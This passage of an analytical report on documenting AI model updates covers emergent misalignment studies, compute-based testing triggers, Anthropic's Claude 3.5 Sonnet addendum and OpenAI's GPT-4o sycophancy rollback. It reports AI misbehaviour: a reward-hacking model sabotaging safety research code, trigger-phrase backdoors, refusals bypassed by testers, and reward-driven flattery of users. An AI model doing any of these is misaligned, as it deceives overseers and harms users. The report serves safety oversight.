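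In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a security class. The misaligned answers largely disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused them. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. That model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so it would have passed an ordinary test suite. The main model, which had no hidden trigger, still refused most plainly harmful requests, so a developer who reran only the refusal tests could have missed the change.

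Later work made the effect easier to produce. Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

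These researchers all trained on narrow data and little else, whereas a real update mixes many kinds of data and includes safety training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes the experiment closest to a developer's actual process. The researchers took a pre-trained model, gave it documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, and then ran reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training afterwards improved its answers in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. The researchers had to supply the documents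 about cheating and choose tasks that allowed it, so 12% isn't an estimate for normal updates.

Evidence from released models is milder and shows both improvements and regressions. GPT-6 Sol and Luna resisted jailbreaks far better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes passages from the GPT-6.2 card in which OpenAI reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and says it adjusted how readily both models refuse high-risk requests. In thezvi's reading, this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI found the regressions because it tested for them, and nobody could have predicted them from the version number.

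These findings are a good reason to retest behaviour after every round of training, but a much weaker reason to write a full card each time. If a developer tests the final version and reports what got worse, a ten-page addendum can serve readers better than a hundred-page card that repeats old results. It is dangerous to skip the tests because the update was small and publish a release note that relies on the old card.

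### How small updates add up

If a developer compares each update only with the one before, which SB 53 leaves open, small changes can add up to a large one without ever crossing a numerical threshold. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its threshold was instead based on the last model to undergo its full set of catastrophic-risk tests, Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic had committed to repeating those tests once a model passed four times the "effective compute" of that earlier model. This measure converts better data and training methods into the extra computing power that would have produced the same improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the threshold, but Anthropic ran a range of safety tests on it anyway.

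Suppose a company has the same 4x trigger and each update multiplies its effective compute by 1.5. Then *n* updates multiply it by 1.5 to the power of *n*.

| Update | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the last fully tested version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 2 | 1.5x | 2.3x |
| 3 | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| 4 | 1.5x | 5.1x |

If the company compares each version with the previous one, the figure is always 1.5x and the trigger never applies. With monthly updates, the model would have about 130 times its original effective compute after a year, without the company ever breaking its rule. If it instead compares each version with the last one it fully tested, the fourth update triggers full tests. Those tests set a new baseline, and the next full tests are due at the eighth update. After the third update, at 3.4x, the company knows that another update of the usual size will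 require full tests, so it can book the outside testers in time.

Even with the right baseline, monthly updates that each add only 10% would not take the total past 4x until the fifteenth, more than a year later. A time limit covers this case. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, even if the model was still below 4x. In its addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, the company explained that the model met neither condition.

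Effective compute also measures ability, so safeguards can weaken while it barely changes. For example, a model might refuse 98% of dangerous requests and lose one percentage point with each update. If the company uses 400 test prompts, chance can produce a difference of about two points between two versions, so each drop looks like noise. After ten updates the model refuses 88%, and a comparison with the original version would clearly show the decline. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on extremism, and GPT-6 Luna worse than its predecessor on self-harm among teenage users, but that neither difference was statistically significant. That is a fair description of each result, but it would stop being reassuring if the next version declined by a similar amount and OpenAI compared it only with GPT-6.

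Keeping an old baseline takes some effort because tests change. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI updated several of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model stays within its instructions and is honest about its work. It reran Astra on the updated tests so that readers could compare it with Sol and Luna, and warned that scores from older cards generally can't be compared directly with new ones. A company that wants to measure drift over a year therefore has to keep the old model available internally and run it through the new tests.

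### Questions to ask, in order

The order matters because a developer that chooses the document's form first may be tempted to run only the tests that form requires. A reviewer can ask the same questions about a published document.

1. **What changed, and since when?** List the changes to the weights, system prompt, tools and safeguards since the last fully tested version, as well as since the previous one.
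2. **Does a law, a code or the company's own framework require a document?** If so, that is the minimum, whatever the answers below.
3. **Could the model have reached a higher risk category, or have the updates together passed the trigger for full testing?** If either is possible, run the full assessment and plan for a new card. If the company relies on a stronger model's results instead, it should name that model and show that the new version is weaker in each relevant area.
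4. **Which conclusions in the existing card depend on how the model behaves?** Rerun those tests on the final version after any retraining, however small, and include some on subjects the training didn't touch.
5. **What got worse?** Compare the results with both baselines. If a safeguard that the card relies on has weakened, fix it before release or revise the conclusion.
6. **Can a reader understand this version from the new document and one earlier card?** If so, an addendum is enough. If the reader needs three or four documents, write a new card, even if the latest update is minor.
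7. **Is everything in the existing card still true of the new version?** If the tests support that, a release note will do. It should give the version's identifier and date, link to the card, and state which tests the company reran.

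## Writing an addendum: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On 22 October 2024, four months after the original release, Anthropic released a retrained version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* covers this version and a new smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The addendum has about ten pages of text, less than a third of them on safety.

### What Anthropic retested and what it took over

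Most of the addendum compares the upgraded Sonnet's abilities with those of the original. The largest gains were in coding. On SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real bugs reported in open-source Python projects, and each fix is checked with tests the model cannot see. The upgraded version solved 49.0% of these problems, up from 33.4% for the original. Anthropic had not used this benchmark in earlier documents, so it also ran the older models on it to show how much of the 49.0% was new.

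The share of problems solved also rose from 64% to 78% in Anthropic's internal coding test, and from 36% to 46% in a simulation of airline customer service. Among the image tests, only the score for reading documents fell, from 95.2% to 94.2%.

Anthropic also asked people to chat with the models and say which answers they preferred. A win rate of 50% means that raters liked a model as much as the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the text, Anthropic lists five areas in which the upgraded version scored above 50%, including document analysis (61%) and creative writing (58%). The accompanying chart also shows two areas in which it scored slightly below 50%, multilingual conversations and harmlessness (48% each). Those two results may be noise, since Anthropic gives neither the number of ratings nor a margin of error, but Anthropic doesn't mention them in the text.

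The addendum gives far fewer numbers for the safety tests. Red teamers covered fourteen policy areas and six languages. Anthropic describes the overall harm rates as "similar to, but slightly improved over" those of the original model, but doesn't give the rates. It also trained the model to resist prompt injection, in which someone feeds a model instructions meant to change its intended behaviour. It reports an improvement there but gives no score.

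To understand every result in the October addendum, readers also need two older documents. The Claude 3 card explains how the refusal tests work and how Anthropic calculates win rates, and the June 2024 addendum defines the internal coding test. The October addendum does not repeat the intended uses, and all it says about the training data is that the model's knowledge ends in April 2024, the same date as for the original.

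### The fall in refusals

Anthropic reran three refusal tests. Two use prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, divided into toxic and non-toxic prompts. The third, XSTest, measures how often a model refuses harmless prompts because they look dangerous.

| Test | Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Upgraded version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals of toxic WildChat prompts | 96.4% | 89.2% | Worse |
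| Wrong refusals of harmless WildChat prompts | 11.0% | 5.3% | Better |
| Wrong refusals on XSTest | 1.7% | 4.3% | Worse |

The first row is the most important for safety. The addendum does not give the number of prompts, but the toxic-prompt scores of all six models in the table are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests 250. If so, the original correctly refused 241 toxic prompts and the upgraded version 223, so the number that the model failed to refuse tripled from 9 to 27.

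A standard test for comparing two proportions shows whether chance could explain this:

1. Together, the two versions refused 464 of 500 prompts, or 92.8%.
2. If both really had that refusal rate, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(0.928 × 0.072 × 2/250), or about 2.3 percentage points.
3. The observed difference is 7.2 points, which is about 3.1 standard errors (z ≈ 3.1).
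4. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about twice in a thousand comparisons (p ≈ 0.002).

This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both versions presumably received the same prompts. A paired test would be better, but it needs the result for each prompt, which Anthropic did not publish. The totals still set limits on the paired z. If the two versions failed on entirely different prompts, 27 prompts got worse and 9 got better, so z is 18/√36, or 3.0. If the upgraded version failed on all 9 prompts that the original failed on, 18 got worse and none got better, so z is 18/√18, or about 4.2. In either case, the fall is unlikely to be chance.

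The addendum's text does not discuss the drop in the rate of correct refusals. Anthropic names the datasets, refers to the Claude 3 card for the method, and points to the table. The table's arrows mark a higher rate of correct refusals as better, so the drop was a regression by Anthropic's own standard. The upgraded version also scored below all three original Claude 3 models, which ranged from 90.0% to 93.6%.

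There is a reasonable case for the change. Developers often can't reduce refusals of harmless requests without also refusing fewer harmful ones, and harmless requests are usually far more common. In a set of 10,000 prompts of which 100 were toxic, the upgraded version would wrongly refuse about 564 fewer harmless prompts and answer about 7 more toxic ones. Many developers would accept that if the seven answers were only crude, but not if they helped someone plan an attack. The rise in refusals on XSTest complicates this explanation, because a model that had simply become more willing to answer should have refused fewer of those prompts too.

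The fall is also hard to reconcile with the slightly improved harm rates in red teaming. The red teamers may have used different kinds of requests, or the model may have answered more toxic prompts without saying anything harmful. Anthropic had the transcripts and could have checked. Two or three sentences under the table would have been enough to explain what kinds of prompts the model had stopped refusing and whether Anthropic intended the change, which most readers of a safety document would want to know.

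### Computer use

The upgraded version could look at screenshots of a computer and respond with mouse movements, clicks and typing, a new ability that the Claude 3 card did not cover. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, it completed 14.9% of the tasks when limited to 15 steps and 22% when Anthropic allowed 50 steps and improved the prompt. People completed about 72%.

Anthropic tested separately for ways to abuse the model's new ability to use a computer. Its red teamers identified risks such as creating accounts in bulk and getting around age checks, but judged none imminent. Anthropic was building new classifiers to detect misuse. It advised customers to run the model on a dedicated virtual machine with limited access to sensitive data and the internet, and to have a person supervise sensitive tasks. This advice is useful in an addendum because users of the original version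 had no reason to take these precautions.

Anthropic then considered whether its existing tests for catastrophic risks were still adequate for a model that could operate a computer. It concluded that they were, and gave a reason for each area:

- **Weapons:** Using a computer adds little risk unless the model also does well on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills.
- **Hacking:** Existing tools can already do most of what computer use makes possible. Novices might find some attacks easier, but those who need that much help probably lack the knowledge to pose an extreme threat.
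- **Autonomy:** The existing tests measure software engineering, and a model doesn't need to see a screen to write software.

A new ability can make old tests incomplete even if the model's scores on them do not change, so this is a good question for any addendum to address. Anthropic based its answer on reasoning it called preliminary, and the addendum reports no catastrophic-risk tests in which the model used a computer. Relying on reasoning without such tests was easier to justify at a success rate of 14.9% than it would be for a model as reliable as a person. Anthropic limited its conclusion to "this level of capability" and promised more research as the ability improved, but did not name a score at which it would revisit the question.

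### Why the full protocol did not apply

Before release, Anthropic tested the upgraded Sonnet's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its hacking skills and its ability to work autonomously. Anthropic found "stronger capabilities across all domains" but judged that the model did not need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the next level above the ASL-2 safeguards it then applied to all its models. The addendum gives no scores for these tests.

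Anthropic had also improved its methods for drawing out a model's abilities since earlier releases, so higher scores could come from a better model, better testing or both. Running the new tests on the original version would have separated the two effects, but the addendum does not report such a comparison.

Anthropic writes that the two new models "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The version in force was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which had taken effect a week earlier, on 15 October. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

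- The model's performance on automated tests in risky areas had improved as much as if Anthropic had used four times the effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of improving performance had accumulated.

The executive responsible for the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary" under the policy, so Anthropic tested the upgraded Sonnet more than its rules required.

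The time limit is particularly relevant to updates. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, but it had no way to measure the effect of later improvements, so it used calendar months for those. The previous policy set the limit at three months. Anthropic doubled it because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones.

Readers cannot check whether the upgraded Sonnet fell below both limits, because the addendum gives no figure for effective compute and does not identify the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. In June 2024 that model was Claude 3 Opus, released in March. If that was still true in October, more than seven months had passed and the six-month condition would seem to have applied. Anthropic may have completed another full assessment by then, or counted the six months from a different point.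 An addendum that relies on limits like these should name the baseline version, the date of its assessment and the new model's measured distance from each limit.

Anthropic describes its tests of the upgraded Sonnet as "comprehensive safety evaluations", which is easy to confuse with the comprehensive assessment defined in its policy. That assessment includes identifying the most likely routes to catastrophe, testing models without the safety training that might hide their abilities, and forecasting how much results could improve before the next round. The findings go into a Capability Report, which Anthropic's chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy use to decide whether the current safeguards are enough. Anthropic states that the models did not trigger the full protocol, which means the policy did not require any of this for the upgraded Sonnet.

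Critics also questioned the trigger. The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether either limit had been reached, and proposed a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that they did not understand the objection. Outsiders could have verified the proposed commitment more easily, by looking for a new assessment every six months.

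Anthropic has since replaced this system. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. An updated model needs a separate analysis at release only if Anthropic judges it "significantly more capable" than every model for which it has already published an analysis of the relevant risks. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, serious misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and the automation of research.

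The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly". An update to a mid-range model would rarely qualify while Anthropic offers a stronger model that it has already analysed. The regular reports should still cover even a small update within about six months, unless Anthropic withdraws that version before the next report's cut-off date. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of the policy online with their effective dates, so readers can check a statement from 2024 against the rules that applied then.

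### What outside testers found

The US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet before release and shared their initial findings with Anthropic. The addendum mentions the tests but not their results. The institutes published those on 19 November, four weeks after the release, in a technical report and a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Customers deciding in October whether to adopt the new version knew only that the tests had taken place.

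US AISI and UK AISI ran many of the same tests on the original version as on the upgraded one. Anthropic's addendum does not report that Anthropic did this in its own tests for catastrophic risks. The institutes had tuned their testing software for both versions of Sonnet, so their comparison of the two is fairer than their comparisons with OpenAI's models in the same report.

| Test | Original | Upgraded |
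|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for technical non-experts (UK, 29 tasks) | 82% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks for security apprentices (UK, 14 tasks) | 29% | 36% |
| Public hacking competition tasks, average success (US, 40 tasks) | 25.3% | 26.5% |
| Improving machine learning models (US, 9 tasks) | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 64% | 66% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 29% | 47% |

The scores in the first two rows count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

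The upgraded version scored higher in every row, but several of the differences are too small to mean much. The apprentice scores of 29% and 36% represent four and five tasks out of 14. NIST's summary presents this one-task difference as a key finding, though with a warning that small differences may fall within the margin of error. In the competition tasks, the scores differ by 1.2 points, and each has a standard error of more than 6. The institutes also found no statistically significant difference in how well the two versions improved machine learning models, despite the 11-point gap.

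General reasoning improved the most, but about half of the gain comes from one of the six task groups, in which the model works out how profitable various activities are. The success rate in that group rose from 30% to 87%, with 30 attempts per model. The other groups also improved on average, so the gain is probably real, but it is less broad than a reader might assume from the overall figure.

US AISI tested biology knowledge with multiple-choice questions about practical research. The upgraded version did about as well as the other models and usually worse than human experts. With software tools, it did slightly better than the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

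Both institutes also tested the safeguards and could routinely get around the model's refusals, as other researchers had with other companies' models. UK AISI reused some methods developed before the upgrade. The upgraded version resisted some of them better than the original did and others worse. A method tuned on the old version will often work less well on a new one because the model has changed, so a lower success rate does not prove that the safeguards are stronger. A developer comparing two versions should also look for new weaknesses.

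The institutes tested a pre-deployment version and cautioned that an updated version might give different results. They also said that nobody should take their findings as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in a public database of AI agents, makes the same point in its summary of the outside tests.

METR, a non-profit organization that measures what AI agents can do, did its own assessment of the model before release. The addendum mentions this assessment in one sentence and gives no results. METR said at the time that it would soon publish a report. In a later talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's Beth Barnes showed preliminary results for the new version on AI research tasks, with a human comparison based on about 44 days of expert work.

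### Two models with one name

During the same talk, Barnes asked Anthropic to "please fix your naming schemes". Anthropic had called both versions Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so people who needed to distinguish them had to invent labels. Anthropic's tables used "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)", and the two institutes used "Sonnet 3.5 (new)" and "Sonnet 3.5 (old)". Labels such as "new" go out of date when the next version appears. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the upgraded version Claude 3.5.1 in *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, and others called it Sonnet 3.6.

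A score reported for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" in a late-2024 study could be from either version, and their scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by more than 15 percentage points. Only the snapshot identifiers, `claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620` and `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`, distinguished them reliably.

The addendum does not give either identifier. Including both on its first page would have let readers match each column of results to a version they could request. The dates in identifiers can also help readers resolve errors in other documents. The institutes' technical report gives the release date as 22 October in its introduction but 10 October in its list of models. The identifier beside the second date ends in 20241022, which confirms that 22 October is correct.

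Scores may not be comparable even when the model version is correctly identified. The AI Agent Index entry explicitly covers the October version but lists 53% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.0% in the addendum. The software around the model may account for the difference, since Anthropic expected better supporting software and prompts to raise its score. An addendum therefore needs to describe the test setup as well as the version so that others can compare their results with it.

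## Updates announced only in release notes: GPT-4o

OpenAI released a series of new GPT-4o versions in ChatGPT between August 2024 and April 2025. It described each in a release note, some only two or three sentences long, whereas Anthropic wrote about ten pages on its retrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last GPT-4o update went wrong within days. OpenAI then explained in unusual detail how it reviews updates, and made promises that outsiders can partly check against its later release notes.

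### The versions, from launch to retirement

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on separate schedules for programmers and ChatGPT users. Programmers could request dated snapshots through the API, while ChatGPT users got whichever version OpenAI was running at the time. The timeline below combines OpenAI's API changelog, its *Model Release Notes* for ChatGPT, and the shutdown dates in its *Deprecations*.

| Date | Where | Event |
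|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | API | GPT-4o launches (`gpt-4o-2024-05-13`); ChatGPT gets it the same month |
| 6 August 2024 | API | New snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` |
| 8 August 2024 | Safety document | System card |
| 12 August 2024 | ChatGPT | Update that users "tend to prefer" |
| 15 August 2024 | API | New alias, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, for the version in ChatGPT |
| 3 September 2024 | ChatGPT | Update: uploaded files and memory |
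| 20 November 2024 | ChatGPT and API | Update: writing and uploaded files; new snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` |
| 29 January 2025 | ChatGPT | Update: newer training data, image analysis, science, more emojis |
| March 2025 | Safety document | Addendum to the card, on image generation |
| 27 March 2025 | ChatGPT and API | Update: instructions, coding, fewer emojis; alias moves to it |
| 24–25 April 2025 | ChatGPT | Update: memory, science, personality |
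| 28–29 April 2025 | ChatGPT | OpenAI restores the previous version |
| 13 February 2026 | ChatGPT | OpenAI retires GPT-4o |
| 17 February 2026 | API | `chatgpt-4o-latest` shuts down |
| 23 October 2026 | API | Scheduled shutdown of the first snapshot |

The release notes list six updates to the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o up to 25 April 2025. A week later, OpenAI said there had been five "major" updates, but did not say which of the six it had left out.

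OpenAI gave a reason for keeping its first note brief. It wrote in August 2024 that it would like to explain exactly how the new version's answers differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still "an ongoing area of research". A small change in tone across millions of conversations is indeed hard to summarize, but that doesn't explain the lack of safety results. OpenAI already had tests for unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, and could have published two numbers from each.

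Later notes had more detail, but OpenAI did not always announce updates where users could easily find them. In *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) complained that the release notes for a significant upgrade consisted of a single tweet. The release notes now have a much longer entry for that date.

Researchers also had trouble accessing the versions used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released an API snapshot and a ChatGPT update on the same day in November 2024, but neither notice makes clear whether they were the same model. In March 2025, OpenAI planned to turn the latest ChatGPT improvements into a dated snapshot within weeks, but its changelog has no entry for one. The alias was therefore the only way to access the 2025 versions through the API, and each time OpenAI pointed it to a new version, the previous one became unavailable. VentureBeat's *OpenAI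 is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes the alias as a text-only chat model, so it also covered less than the full model.

*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to programmers after removing it from ChatGPT. As of July 2026, OpenAI had not yet listed shutdown dates for the August and November 2024 snapshots. Outside researchers still cannot measure how flattering GPT-4o was in April 2025 compared with March, because those snapshots are older and neither 2025 version is available to test.

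### What the system card tested

OpenAI's card of 8 August 2024 does not identify any snapshot. In the main text, OpenAI compares an early model with a "deployed" one, and in an appendix, it compares the text model "currently" in production with a "new" GPT-4o for voice conversations. Readers can't tell whether the production model was the May snapshot, the August snapshot released two days before the card, or a ChatGPT version that had no identifier. OpenAI updated ChatGPT again four days after publishing the card.

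The appendix compares the new model with the production model. On text prompts, both avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time overall. The new model did better on sexual content involving minors (98% against 95%) but worse on non-violent wrongdoing (97% against 99%), and it refused slightly more harmless requests. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, so these differences may be noise. None of the six release notes contains even a comparison like this.

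Two published copies of the card also give different figures for a main result. In the PDF, OpenAI reports that GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers on 95% of text prompts and 93% of audio prompts. On the web page, OpenAI gives 99% and 100%, which match the figures for the new model in the PDF's appendix. For text, that means one unsafe answer in a hundred instead of five. OpenAI may have used another version of the model or another set of prompts, or corrected a mistake. If it had put a snapshot identifier beside each score, readers could at least have checked whether the version differed.

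Most of the new material in the card concerns speech. OpenAI also tested text and images, but found no risks beyond those in its older cards for GPT-4 and GPT-4's image abilities, and referred readers to them. The card therefore relied most on earlier documents for GPT-4o's behaviour in written conversations, which OpenAI would update more often than any other part of the model.

The card's training data cutoff was soon out of date for ChatGPT. The card states that OpenAI pre-trained the model on data up to October 2023, but the January 2025 update extended the training data to June 2024. In January, OpenAI also reported gains on science and mathematics tests, without giving scores, and did not say whether it had repeated the card's tests for severe risks.

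The missing severe-risk results probably mattered little. With ten attempts per task, the GPT-4o in the card solved 19% of hacking challenges at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. A modest update was unlikely to make it dangerous at hacking. But OpenAI rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's text just above the line between Low and Medium risk, because the model's political articles and chatbots outperformed professional human writing in three of twelve comparisons. Updates to a model's personality could plausibly change that result, but OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy a model rated Medium.

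In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI reported that people in early testing had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together," and called for more research on emotional reliance over longer periods. The card includes no test for sycophancy, and nine months later OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the review that decides whether an update is released.

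### How OpenAI reviewed an update

OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025 describes the checks a candidate went through before release. They did not all apply to every update.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Every candidate |
| Expert spot checks | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful to experienced staff who talked with it | Every candidate |
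| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Every candidate; a bad result could block the launch |
| Frontier-risk tests | Whether the model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons | Potentially frontier models |
| Red teaming | Known harms and possible new ones | Frontier models and risky new products |
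| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage when a small number of users tried the model | Candidates that looked like an improvement after the safety checks |

In August 2024 OpenAI described its first ChatGPT update as "not a new frontier-class model". Under these rules, such an update would not need tests for severe risks, and OpenAI would not write a system card for it. Updates without this public document therefore tended to lack the most demanding tests too.

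The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested whether people could misuse the model. Sycophancy harms someone who isn't misusing the model, such as a person who describes a reckless plan and gets encouragement. OpenAI measured some failures that affect ordinary users, including made-up facts and deception, but used those results mainly to track its progress rather than to block a release.

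### The update of 24 and 25 April 2025

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before this update. The update's training changes included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

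A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the total scores are:

- candid answer: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.9 − 0.4*w*
- flattering answer: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.7 + 0.2*w*

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds one third. As *w* rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the candid answer's score falls from 0.78 to 0.74, while the flattering answer's rises from 0.76 to 0.78. A modest change in the weights can therefore teach the model to flatter people without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no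 evidence that this happened broadly.

The updated model generally did well in offline evaluations, including those for behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The staff who tried it by hand did not have sycophancy on their list of things to check. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off".

The automated tests and A/B results were good, but testers had doubts about the update. OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake in the episode was that OpenAI gave more weight to those results than to the judgment of the people who had talked to the model.

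The A/B test was also not a fully independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and also counted thumbs-ups in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would probably score well. Testing it on ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident without making the measure any better. OpenAI acknowledged in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

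OpenAI released the update to users between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. In the release note, OpenAI announced better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and "subtle changes to the way it responds", meant to guide conversations towards productive outcomes. The note did not mention the new reward signal. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the company published no new benchmark results and did not yet offer the update through the API. Outside researchers therefore could not run automated tests on it through `chatgpt-4o-latest`, even though OpenAI had created that alias to follow ChatGPT.

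OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted the update as improving "both intelligence and personality". The technology site The Decoder reported that he also admitted it "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix.

OpenAI watched early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday 28 April. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. The faulty version was fully deployed for about three days, so most companies would not have finished an addendum about it in that time.

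### What an addendum would have caught

A requirement to publish test results does not reveal problems that the developer hasn't measured. If OpenAI had published an addendum like Anthropic's on 25 April, it would probably have been reassuring. It could have accurately reported good scores for behaviour, satisfied users and acceptable results on the usual safety tests. It would not have included a sycophancy score, because OpenAI's review did not test for sycophancy.

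An addendum could still have helped if it had covered more than scores. A description of what had changed in training would have included the thumbs-up signal. Outside researchers could then have asked, even without access to the model, whether rewarding approval might encourage flattery and what OpenAI had done to check. A list of what OpenAI had not tested might have prompted the same question internally. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so anyone matching its principles to tests would have found that sycophancy had none.

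The addendum would also have needed to include the testers' doubts, because a document that claimed to summarize OpenAI's evaluation would have been misleading without them. A release note could omit them without saying anything false. Including them might not have changed the decision to launch, though, because the people who approved it already knew about them.

An addendum published on release day also comes too late to prevent a bad release. It can only help people recognize the problem sooner, and in this case users recognized it within a weekend without one. To prevent the release, OpenAI would have needed to share the description or the model with outsiders beforehand, or to run the missing test itself.

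Such a test can be simple. A developer could show the old and new versions the same weak business plan, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and ask for a rating out of ten. If the old version rates the plan half a point higher on average when it is presented as the user's own, and the new version rates it two points higher, the update has made the model more flattering. The test would miss some forms of the problem, such as encouraging someone's anger, but it would measure flattery, which a thumbs-up rating cannot.

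An addendum would have been most useful after the failure. If it had included an identifier for each version, both versions' results on the same tests, and a description of the training change, researchers could have studied how the failure came about. OpenAI's later account explains much of this, but it includes no test scores and no way to request the model.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

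On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to change how it releases updates. Three of the promises matter most for documentation:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch, even if the evidence was only a tester's impression and the A/B results were good.
- OpenAI would announce updates to ChatGPT's models whether they were "subtle" or not.
- It would explain the known limitations of each incremental update, as it did for major launches.

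OpenAI has largely kept the promise to announce updates. Ten days after making it, the company announced a change to GPT-4o's system instructions that affected only when the model chose to use its image tool. In January 2026 it announced a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's personality, and in March an update meant mainly to stop GPT-5.3 Instant from ending its answers with teasers. Before May 2025, OpenAI might well have made changes this small without announcing them.

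However, OpenAI did not always announce changes in the release notes when it made them. On 6 June 2025 it announced there that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier, and the notes have no entry for the deployment. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a question in two of its settings and, by mistake, in a third. The first entry about this is dated 4 February, 25 days later.

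Some announcements also contain very little. OpenAI moved `chat-latest`, the successor to `chatgpt-4o-latest`, to new ChatGPT versions on 24 June and 6 August 2026. The changelog for programmers lists the dates but does not describe what changed, and the model release notes have no entry for either day. OpenAI may still have told users about the changes, since it keeps a separate log, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and the model release notes also omit launches as prominent as GPT-5.1. But someone trying to reconstruct what changed has to search several places.

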